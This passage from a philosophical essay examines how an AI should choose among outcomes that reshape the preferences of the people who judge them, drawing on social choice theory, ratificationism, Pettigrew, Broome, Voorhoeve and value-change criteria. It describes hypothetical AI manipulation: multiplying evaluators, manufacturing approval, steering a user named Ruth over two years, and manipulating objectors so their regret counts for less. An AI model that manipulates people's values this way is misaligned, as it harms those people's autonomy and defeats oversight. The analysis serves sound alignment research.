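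Two further results, both assuming at least three options, explain why designers might settle for drawing a ballot. If a strategy-proof scheme (one that never rewards misreporting) also never selects an option that everyone ranks below some other option, it must choose a dictator at random, with fixed probabilities. Gibbard credits this result to Hugo Sonnenschein. If we also require that there never be another lottery everyone would prefer, the scheme must have a single dictator. The proof uses a compromise like Y, which both sides prefer to their chances in the draw.

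Reducing the role of chance does not avoid the problem. Barbera (1977) proves in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* that any such mechanism respecting unanimity is either open to manipulation or dictatorial. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) show in *The impossibility of extending random dictatorship to weak preferences* that no extension of the random draw to voters with ties in their rankings is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker definition of strategy-proofness. Gibbard calls the draw, like his other examples, "unattractive".

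If designers know enough about the evaluators' utility functions to rule out some strengths of preference, they may not need a scheme that prevents misreporting under all of them. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer requires only that voters whose utility functions belong to a specified set have no reason to misreport. The draw would be unnecessary if an AI could read the evaluators' preferences directly and nobody could alter those preferences for strategic reasons, because there would be no misreporting to prevent.

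Ignoring strength of preference has one clear advantage when outcomes produce their own evaluators. In the earlier example with a thousand outcomes, one evaluator rated its own outcome highly enough for it to win, even though the other 999 ranked it last. If we instead draw one of the thousand ballots with equal probability, that outcome has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen, however strongly its evaluator prefers it. But that chance is still too high if the outcome is terrible.

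The AI can also affect which ballots go into the hat. With one ballot for each evaluator in the three-option table, A gets one, B gets two and C gets one. If the AI finds fifty slight variations on C, and each produces people who prefer something very like C, the hat gains fifty more ballots for futures of that kind. Gibbard's theorem assumes a fixed list of voters, so although it guarantees that they have no reason to lie, an AI may still have a reason to create more of them.

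### The stable option that the present evaluator likes best

A stability filter rejects A but does not distinguish between B and C. The utility function u_0, which is fixed in advance, rejects C but allows A. A rule that keeps only the stable options and then chooses the one with the highest u_0 score avoids both A and C. In the three-option table, u_0 gives B a score of 6 and C a score of 1, so this rule selects B.

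This rule closely resembles one in decision theory. As Weirich interprets him, William Harper recommends discarding the options that are not ratifiable and choosing the remaining one with the highest expected utility, as judged just before acting. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes in his blog post *Back to ratificationism?* that the final step could instead use each option's expected utility on the supposition that you choose it. Applied to preferences, the first version scores B and C by u_0 and picks B, while the second compares their self-ratings and picks C.

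Weirich has a good argument for the second version when only beliefs change. A demon predicts which of two options someone will choose. If the prediction is right, she gets 1 for choosing the first option or 2 for choosing the second, and if it is wrong, she gets nothing. The demon is reliable, so both options are ratifiable and she should obviously choose the second. But if she thinks beforehand that the demon probably predicted the first, then under Harper's rule she should choose the first. Weirich objects that her earlier beliefs are out of date as soon as she decides, because she can infer the demon's prediction from her decision.

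This argument does not carry over to preferences. The person facing the demon wants the same thing throughout, and her choice gives her new information. In the three-option table, the evaluator before the choice and the one produced by C are both fully informed and differ only in what they want, so replacing u_0 with u_C does not correct an outdated belief. One could still hold that people in a future have the best claim to judge it, but that is a moral view that needs its own defence.

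### What the combined rule costs

B scores one point lower than A under u_0, but choosing B lets the AI avoid a conflict with people who want it to undo its choice. That seems worthwhile unless u_0 already counts their regret, in which case the rule overrides the present evaluator on a matter she has considered.

Stability can also cost far more than a point. Weirich discusses a case called the Shell Game, in which a reliable predictor sets the payoffs according to which of three options he expects:

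| Option chosen | Payoff if he expected P | Payoff if he expected Q | Payoff if he expected R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| R | 0 | 100 | 20 |

Someone who chooses Q learns that R would have yielded 100 points, and someone who chooses R learns that Q would have yielded 200. Only P is ratifiable, and it yields 1. Weirich thinks the rational choice is R, which yields 20, even though the person will wish she had chosen Q. It is hard to disagree, because choosing P would mean giving up 19 points to avoid regret.

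A small change to the three-option table creates the same problem for an AI. If B's evaluator scored A at 7 instead of 5, the people in A would prefer B and the people in B would prefer A. C would then be the only stable option, so the combined rule would select it instead of B, although u_0 gives C a score of 1.

In the changed table, the AI's choice between A and C also depends on B, an option it is not going to choose. If B became unavailable, A would be stable again and the combined rule would choose A over C. Brandt and Harrenstein mention a diner who picks apple pie over brownies but switches to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse. The combined rule violates a consistency condition they develop to rule out such dependence, which requires the chosen set to stay the same if some of the rejected options disappear.

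Adding the stability filter can give the AI a new reason to use the treatment that makes people content with A. Suppose u_0 scores A\*, which is A with this treatment, at 6.5. An AI that only maximises u_0 chooses plain A and leaves its inhabitants dissatisfied but unmanipulated. The combined rule excludes A, and A\* beats B by half a point, so the AI chooses A\*. To remove the reason for treatment, u_0 must count the treatment as worse than the whole point by which A beats B. More generally, the better an unstable option looks to the present evaluator, the more strongly she must object to manipulating people to make it stable, if the AI is to have no reason to do so.

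Designers can avoid the jump to C by reversing the order. The AI first shortlists the options whose u_0 scores are within one point of the highest, then prefers any stable option on that list. With the original table, the shortlist contains A and B, and the AI chooses B because it is stable. With the changed table, neither is stable, so the AI falls back on u_0 and chooses A, since C is not on the shortlist. This version limits how much u_0 value the AI can give up for stability, but the margin is still arbitrary, as it is in the fixed shortlist, and A\* would still be shortlisted and chosen.

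Decision theorists face a similar trade-off. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that no plausible theory whose advice stays the same while a person makes up her mind satisfies Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, the principle requires that if you would prefer one option on learning that an event will happen, and also on learning that it will not, you should prefer it without knowing which. Gallow's result concerns changes of belief and does not directly apply to the combined rule, but it suggests that the trouble with stability is not simply a product of badly chosen examples.

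### When no option is stable

If the stability filter removes everything, the combined rule gives no answer, and designers need to decide beforehand what the AI should do.

Harper's solution is to allow lotteries, since choosing between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probabilities is ratifiable. He regards cases where a person cannot randomise as pathological. Weirich disagrees, since a person who cannot toss a coin still has to go somewhere. A related proposal is that the man should be perfectly undecided between the cities, but Schwarz points out that this makes him no safer if Death can predict how his indecision will turn out. The coin toss in the marriage case fails for a similar reason, as the woman's preferences adapt to whichever result she gets.

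Weirich proposes a weaker test that at least one option always passes. There is a *path* from one option to another if a person could get from the first to the second by a series of switches, each to something at least as good by the standards she would have at that point. One option *opposes* another if a person who got the second would prefer the first, and no path leads from the first back to the second. An option passes the test if it is *unopposed*, meaning that no other option opposes it. A person may still regret choosing an unopposed option, but if she switches to one she prefers, a path leads back to her original choice.

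A finite list of options always has an unopposed one. Suppose we start with any option and, whenever something opposes the current option, move to that. We can never return to an option we have left, because any way back would include a path that the definition of opposition rules out. Since the list is finite, we must eventually reach an option that nothing opposes.

In the marriage case, each option leads back to the other, so both are unopposed. In Bykvist's example with three lives, the preferences run in a circle and all three are unopposed. Brandt and Harrenstein reach a similar result by considering sets of options. A set can be stable if there is no reason to drop any of its members and a reason against adding anything else. One of their examples has the same circular pattern, and the stable set contains all three options.

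In the original three-option table, B opposes A, because A's inhabitants would prefer B and no path leads back to A. B and C are unopposed. Weirich chooses among the unopposed options by the payoff each would have if the person chose it. This rule works well in the Shell Game, where it selects R. With changing preferences, the rule amounts to picking the option with the highest self-rating, so it selects C.

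Designers can keep Weirich's test but make the final choice by u_0 instead, which gives B in the original table. In the changed table, where A and B lead to each other, all three options are unopposed and u_0 selects A. That seems better than C, although the people in A will wish they had B. If designers use this test only when no option is stable, the changed table still gives C. To avoid C, they have to use the test from the start and accept that the AI will sometimes choose an unstable option when a stable one is available.

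For the woman deciding whether to marry, the choice now depends entirely on the fixed function, u_0. If her standards today are the relaxed ones she would keep by staying single, u_0 favours marriage, whereas Weirich's own rule would have her stay single. Whichever she does, she will want to switch, so the AI also needs a rule for which of her later requests to grant.

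## Deciding how much each possible set of preferences counts

Fixing a utility function and restricting the choice to top-ranked options both leave the AI following a single evaluator. It could instead give weight to several. For the woman deciding whether to marry, it could combine the standards she has today with those she would have after the wedding. The designers would then have to decide which evaluators to include and how much weight to give each.

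### Which evaluators get a say

The most inclusive approach adds up the scores of every evaluator who could exist. If the four evaluators in the three-option table count equally, A totals 17, B 22 and C 13, so B wins. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports sums of this kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the theorem assumes that the AI and all the individuals obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that the individuals share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Under these assumptions, the AI must maximise a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, with weights that do not depend on the outcome. This removes the feedback, because the same functions judge every outcome.

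C does badly in this sum partly because the evaluators produced by A and B score it at 0 and 2. But if the AI brings about C, nobody with those views will ever exist. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) argues that in judging what is prudent, you should consider only how you would feel about each life while living it, not your opinion of it from outside. In 2010 Bykvist made the same claim about how good a life is for you.

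The marriage case shows the appeal of this view. The single evaluator scores marriage at 8 and single life at 6, while the married evaluator scores them at −2 and 0, so both options average 3. The tie depends on an enthusiasm for marriage that the woman will keep only if she does not marry. Bykvist leaves this enthusiasm out and compares the married evaluator's −2 for marriage with the single evaluator's 6 for single life, so on his view she should stay single.

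This is the self-rating rule, which selects C in the three-option table. However, unlike A's and B's evaluators, the present evaluator exists whatever the AI does. Someone could agree that merely possible evaluators are irrelevant and still want to count her low score for C.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group that must decide jointly. One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. At present she scores police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and score police work at 10 and conservation at 1. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay as they are.

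Pettigrew scores a possible course of events, s, by averaging the scores it gets from the selves who exist in it:

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

Here Uᵢ(s) is the score that the self at time i gives, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1 and can differ from one course of events to another.

Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α. Police work then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7, that is, if her future self gets more than 2/7 of the weight. The preferences of the conservation officer she might have become don't count when scoring her life in the police, so Pettigrew and Bykvist agree on this point.

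If Aneri does not know how a career will turn out, she averages over the possibilities using only her present beliefs. Pettigrew justifies treating beliefs and values differently by considering a group in which one member decides for everyone. The others have a complaint if she uses only her own values, but not if she uses her own well-informed beliefs, since they all want true beliefs.

The average can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. A woman might rate adopting a child equally highly now and in five years, but for different reasons. She now likes quiet children and expects a quiet child, whereas in five years she will like noisy children and expect a noisy one. Averaging her overall ratings hides this disagreement. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail that no past, present or possible future self cares about any further detail. The problem should be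 smaller for idealised evaluators, because they all know the same facts.

Pettigrew also considers scoring each moment of a life by what the person values at that moment, which is close to using self-ratings alone. He objects to this rule for two reasons. First, Chinara wants to have written a novel but sees no value in a half-written one, and she will stop caring about having written it once she finishes. She will never have what she values at the time, so under this rule she should not start, although starting seems perfectly reasonable. Second, the rule makes it too easy to justify changing one's values. Aneri should join the police however drastically she had to change, provided that her new values fitted the job slightly better than her present ones fit conservation. But if only present values counted, nobody could have a good reason to outgrow them.

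Pettigrew argues that we can't avoid choosing weights by asking people which preferences they would like to have. A man who prefers to remain childless may wish that he preferred being a parent. But these wishes can change along with the preferences, Pettigrew says, so we would have to decide how much each set of wishes counts too. And when a wish and a preference conflict, he sees no general reason to revise the preference and keep the wish.

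### How much weight lets manufactured approval win

We can apply the idea to the three-option table by adding k times each option's self-rating to its score from the present evaluator:

- A gets 7 + 4k
- B gets 6 + 6k
- C gets 1 + 10k

A wins if k is below 0.5, B if it is between 0.5 and 1.25, and C if it is above 1.25. The later evaluator's share of the total weight is k/(1 + k), so A wins if this share is below one third and C wins if it is above five ninths.

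| k | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 18 | 21 |

Equal weights select B, which seems a sensible compromise, but this result depends on C's inhabitants giving C only 10. If the AI could make them a little more enthusiastic, so that they gave it 12, C would win with 13. In general, C beats B once its self-rating exceeds 6 + 5/k. This threshold is 11 when k is 1, and 56 when k is 0.1. With a smaller weight, the AI has to manufacture more approval, but if scores have no upper limit, no positive weight is small enough to rule out C.

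An upper limit on scores helps by limiting how much the present evaluator can lose. If all scores lie between 0 and 10, self-ratings can add at most 10k points to one option's lead over another, so the present evaluator never loses more than 10k points compared with her favourite option. The weight k then works much like the margin in a fixed shortlist, and the designers have the same difficulty choosing it.

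Lowering k also reduces how much the AI gains by changing people instead of improving their lives. In the earlier example with many outcomes, q was the present evaluator's score, and g, the amount added by the change of evaluator, had three times the standard deviation of q. The combined score is (1 + k)q + kg, so g accounts for 9k² / ((1 + k)² + 9k²) of its variance. That share is 69% when k is 1, 50% when k is 0.5 and 7% when k is 0.1, compared with 90% for self-ratings alone.

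### Setting the weights by closeness

Pettigrew bases the weights on Parfit's idea that psychological connections between a person's selves often matter more than the mere fact that they are the same person. He gives a self more weight the more closely it is connected to the present one. The connections he considers are shared values, shared memories and beliefs, and sacrifices one self has made that benefit another.

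The first kind gives past selves a claim, which Brandt denied. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine spent years practising and studying for a life in a band, but two weeks ago she came to care far more about particle physics. Her earlier self's work helped her get her university place, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to what that self was working for. He compares her to a woman who considers her late grandmother's hopes because her grandmother made sacrifices for her.

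Giving weight to past selves also helps an AI answer later requests. Suppose it has brought about A, and the people there ask it to switch to B. If u_0, the evaluator from before the choice, has weight p and A's evaluator has the rest, A scores 4 + 3p and B scores 8 − 2p. The AI should agree unless p is above 0.8. An AI that followed u_0 alone would always refuse.

Weighting by closeness should also make it harder for C to win. If β is the later evaluator's share of the weight, A scores 7 − 3β, C scores 1 + 9β, and B scores 6 whatever β is. C beats B only if β is above five ninths, and C's inhabitants have so little in common with present people that they would probably get a much smaller share.

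But the same discount applies to people who object. With a β of 0.5, A scores 5.5 and loses to B, whereas with a β of 0.2 it scores 6.4 and wins. An AI could therefore get A chosen by making the people in A so unlike us that their regret hardly counts.

Closeness is also a poor guide to whether a change is for the better. A woman who grows out of a racist upbringing may end up as far from her old values as one who joins a cult. And Pettigrew's theory is about the selves of one person, whereas the grandchildren in the valley are different people from the present residents. They share no memories with the residents and may share few of their values, but they will live beside the forest or the reservoir. It may be reasonable for a person to care less about her own distant future self, but it is harder to justify giving other people less weight because they are unlike us.

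### Can we compare the scores?

All these sums assume that the evaluators use the same scale. Pettigrew measures the strength of a person's preferences by the gambles she would accept. If her worst outcome scores 0, her best scores 1, and she is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, then the third outcome scores 0.7. But 0 and 1 are arbitrary, and the scores would represent the same preferences if we doubled them all or added five to each.

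These changes matter as soon as we combine evaluators. If we double every score given by C's evaluator, nobody's preferences change, but C now gets 1 + 20k. C then wins whenever k is above 0.375, A wins whenever it is below, and B never wins.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, traces this kind of error to a confusion between what a preference is about and what brings it about. In one of his examples, comfort is addictive, so the more comfort a person has, the more she cares about comfort compared with excitement. Let h be the comfort she has now, and let c and e be the amounts of comfort and excitement in an option she is considering. Two formulas describe her preferences equally well:

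U = (h/100) log c + (1 − h/100) log e

V = log c + (100/h − 1) log e

V is U multiplied by 100/h, so for any given h the two formulas rank all options the same way. One possible life has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and another has 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. She prefers the first if she has 60 units of comfort and the second if she has 40, so both are stable.

To get self-ratings, we set h equal to c. U then gives 3.93 to both lives, while V gives 6.55 to the comfortable life and 9.83 to the exciting one, although both formulas describe exactly the same preferences. Broome concludes that neither result measures how well off she would be. In the formulas, h is a cause of her preferences and c is an object of them, and a self-rating uses one quantity in both roles.

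Better psychology would not fill the gap. Harsanyi argued that people subject to all the same causes would have the same preferences, so a single function covers everyone. Broome accepts that such a function exists but points out that it contains a separate ranking for each set of causes. Likewise, an AI that could predict perfectly how each future would shape people could fill in every row of the three-option table, but it would still have no common scale for comparing the rows.

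Pettigrew is more hopeful, because he thinks the strength of a desire is a real psychological quantity. It shows in how disappointed people are when they do not get what they want and in the risks they take to get it. Harsanyi gives the example of a person who risks his life to escape a despotic government so that he can go to university. If Pettigrew is right, U and V cannot both measure how strongly the woman wants comfort, even though they agree about what she prefers.

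Finding the right scale is still difficult. If we give every evaluator's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, a man who imagines ever more horrible tortures raises his score for lemon ice cream. We could instead look for a preference that the change has not affected. If joining the police does not affect how much more Aneri likes chocolate ice cream than vanilla, that difference could serve as a common unit. But it would not provide a common zero, which matters when different choices produce different selves. If we add 5 to every score given by A's evaluator, the differences between her scores stay the same, but A gets 7 + 9k and beats the other options for any k below 6. Pettigrew thinks a closely related method can succeed where these fail.

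Broome is also sure that we can compare how well off different people are, but he denies that we can do it on the basis of preferences. If he is right, the designers need some other standard for comparing evaluators. They need to settle it before the AI starts, or the AI could raise an outcome's score by influencing how people's enthusiasm is measured.

### Giving up on weights

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve doubts that any weighting would solve the problem. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's preferences. With an artist's preferences, Paul scores his present life at 0.8 and the banker's life at 0.3. With a banker's preferences, he would score the banker's life at the maximum of 1. Both sets of preferences are already those he would have after ideal deliberation with full information,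 so further idealisation will not decide between them.

Banking has the higher self-rating, 1 against 0.8. Voorhoeve objects that this neglects Paul's interest in which preferences he has. Being committed to art includes wanting to go on caring about it, and someone who did not mind what he cared about would hardly have commitments. Paul's present preferences favour art, but if he becomes a banker, using them would mean judging his life by values he no longer holds. If we add k times the self-rating to the present score, banking has the higher total once k exceeds 2.5.

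A compromise has some of both faults. Suppose we weight Paul's preferences by how long he holds them, and he spends thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker. In his last year at the bank, evening classes in art appreciation would still count as good for him, although he sees no point in them.

Voorhoeve thinks this trouble arises when people change their minds about which preferences it is good to have, as well as changing their tastes. A change of taste alone need not cause it. If a woman who cares only about pleasure switches from preferring fish to preferring steak, we can still compare her dinners by how much she enjoys them.

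Voorhoeve suggests using a list of things that people with different values can all recognise as important, such as health, leisure, family life, success in one's main projects, and the conditions people need to keep or develop the values they want. The usual objection is that a list does not fully respect each person's own view of her good. Voorhoeve replies that when preferences change, no measure based on preferences fully respects that view either.

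An AI's designers who did this would be going back to the lists that idealised preferences were meant to replace, and they might leave something out. Voorhoeve proposes his list as a public standard of welfare for questions of justice, where omissions do less damage than they would in the only goal of a powerful AI. Designers could also use a list to help choose between evaluators without replacing them. If the people in C are in poor health and have no close relationships, we have a reason to distrust their score of 10.

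### Which changes of preference deserve weight

We could instead count a later evaluator only if her preferences came about in an acceptable way. Two versions of a story can test the proposed criteria. Ruth lives in a city and wants to stay there. In the first version, her AI assistant tells her accurately what living in a village is like. She spends a month in one, loves it, and decides to move. In the second, the assistant has found that people with fewer interests are easier to please. Over two years, it stops mentioning concerts and friends' invitations, and responds warmly whenever she talks about the countryside. She ends up wanting to move as much as in the first version, and is just as happy afterwards.

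Pettigrew's discussion of deathbed conversions suggests one test. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified of dying and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values have probably not changed and that fear is interfering with his ability to act on them. Brenda's values do change when she sees Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and it seems fine for her to call a priest as she is dying after a car accident on the way home. This distinction works well for panic and temptation, but it does not help with Ruth, because by the end of either story she really does want to live in a village.

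**Control over the change.** Ammann (2023), in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, calls a value change illegitimate if something significantly impedes the person's ability to determine the change for herself and to correct its course. Ruth's month in the village passes this test because she chose to go and could have come home. The second story fails because she took no active part in the change and the assistant hid the things that might have made her reconsider.

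Ammann worries that an AI predicting what people want will become more accurate by making them easier to predict. An assistant might narrow someone's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. A commenter replied that an AI might equally gain by making people less predictable, if this made them easier to satisfy. Ammann's test would rule out either kind of influence if it took away people's control.

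The test depends on how much control counts as enough. Children have little control over how their values form, and parents rely on this when they pay for piano lessons, for example. If Ruth judges afterwards whether she had enough control, the assistant can influence her answer, so someone has to set the threshold beforehand.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning from changes in values. If Ruth has only discovered what village life is like, the AI can follow her better-informed preferences. If her values have really changed, the new ones may not be better informed in any sense. They note that adding up the preferences of a person's different selves raises hard questions about how much weight each should get, and ignores the practical unity that makes someone a single person.

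They propose that a general-purpose AI follow the ideal of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy preferences. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what people want, helps them make hard choices without deciding for them, and lets their values develop without manipulating or restricting them. Ruth's assistant does all this in the first story but clearly does not in the second.

This is good advice for an AI that helps someone plan a move. It is less useful for an AI that must choose between A, B and C, because it cannot leave the decision to people whose values depend on what it decides. The ideal also requires already understanding what counts as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on such standards together, which is fairer than leaving the standards to the designers. But those people would have to agree before the AI can influence what they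 find acceptable.

**Limits on influence.** Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want. They propose that an AI promote people's well-being as best it can estimate it, within five constraints. These give mixed results for Ruth:

| Constraint | Month in the village | Two years of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Her wants, goals, commitments and values do not conflict too much | Passes | Passes |
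| She endorses the process, judged by her final preferences | Passes | Passes |
| Her preferences stay close enough to a baseline | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit |
| The beliefs behind her preferences do not become less accurate | Passes | Fails if she comes to underrate the city |
| When the AI is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open | Passes | Fails if the AI is unsure |

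The second constraint has the same weakness as self-ratings. The third can favour manipulation over learning. Suppose Ruth's wish to live in a village would have stayed at 2 out of 10 without the assistant. In the first story, where she learns from an honest conversation, it jumps to 8 in the first month and stays there. In the second, where the assistant steers her, it rises by a quarter of a point each month and reaches 8 after two years. Kanwal and Tran add up the distance from the baseline at every step and compare the total with a fixed budget. Over 24 months, the total is 144 points for learning and 75 for manipulation, so a budget of 100 would rule out the honest conversation and allow the steering. They also limit the distance at any one time, but it reaches 6 points in both stories, so that limit would either allow both or rule out both.

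A different baseline could help. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education we might compare an AI with a human tutor. If we compare Ruth's assistant with a well-informed friend, who would also have told her about the village, the first story involves little extra influence. But the choice of baseline then largely determines which influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the baseline, the limits and the distance measures all involve value judgements, which they leave open.

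Only the last two of the five constraints can distinguish between the stories in the right way, and each can fail to detect the manipulation. The assistant might keep Ruth's beliefs about the city perfectly accurate while training her not to care about concerts. It might also be quite sure what she wants because it shaped her preferences itself.

Even a perfect test for manipulation could backfire if the AI used it only to set weights. Suppose that manipulated evaluators get no weight and that the present evaluator's score then decides. C drops to 1, as intended. But if the AI manipulates the people in A, their complaints no longer count and A's score rises to 7, more than B's 6. The AI would then have a reason to manipulate anyone likely to object. To avoid this, manipulation has to count against the outcome itself, either by ruling out outcomes that involve it or by giving them a penalty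 larger than anything the AI could gain.

Each criterion therefore needs a standard that the designers fix in advance, but that standard can be much narrower than a complete utility function. Later people could revise their views about forests, marriage or art, and the AI would follow the new views as long as it had not manipulated people into holding them. Revisions to the standard itself are harder to handle. If later people can change what counts as manipulation, the AI has a reason to influence that change. But if the standard is fixed, the AI will keep applying today's idea of manipulation even after people have found a better one.
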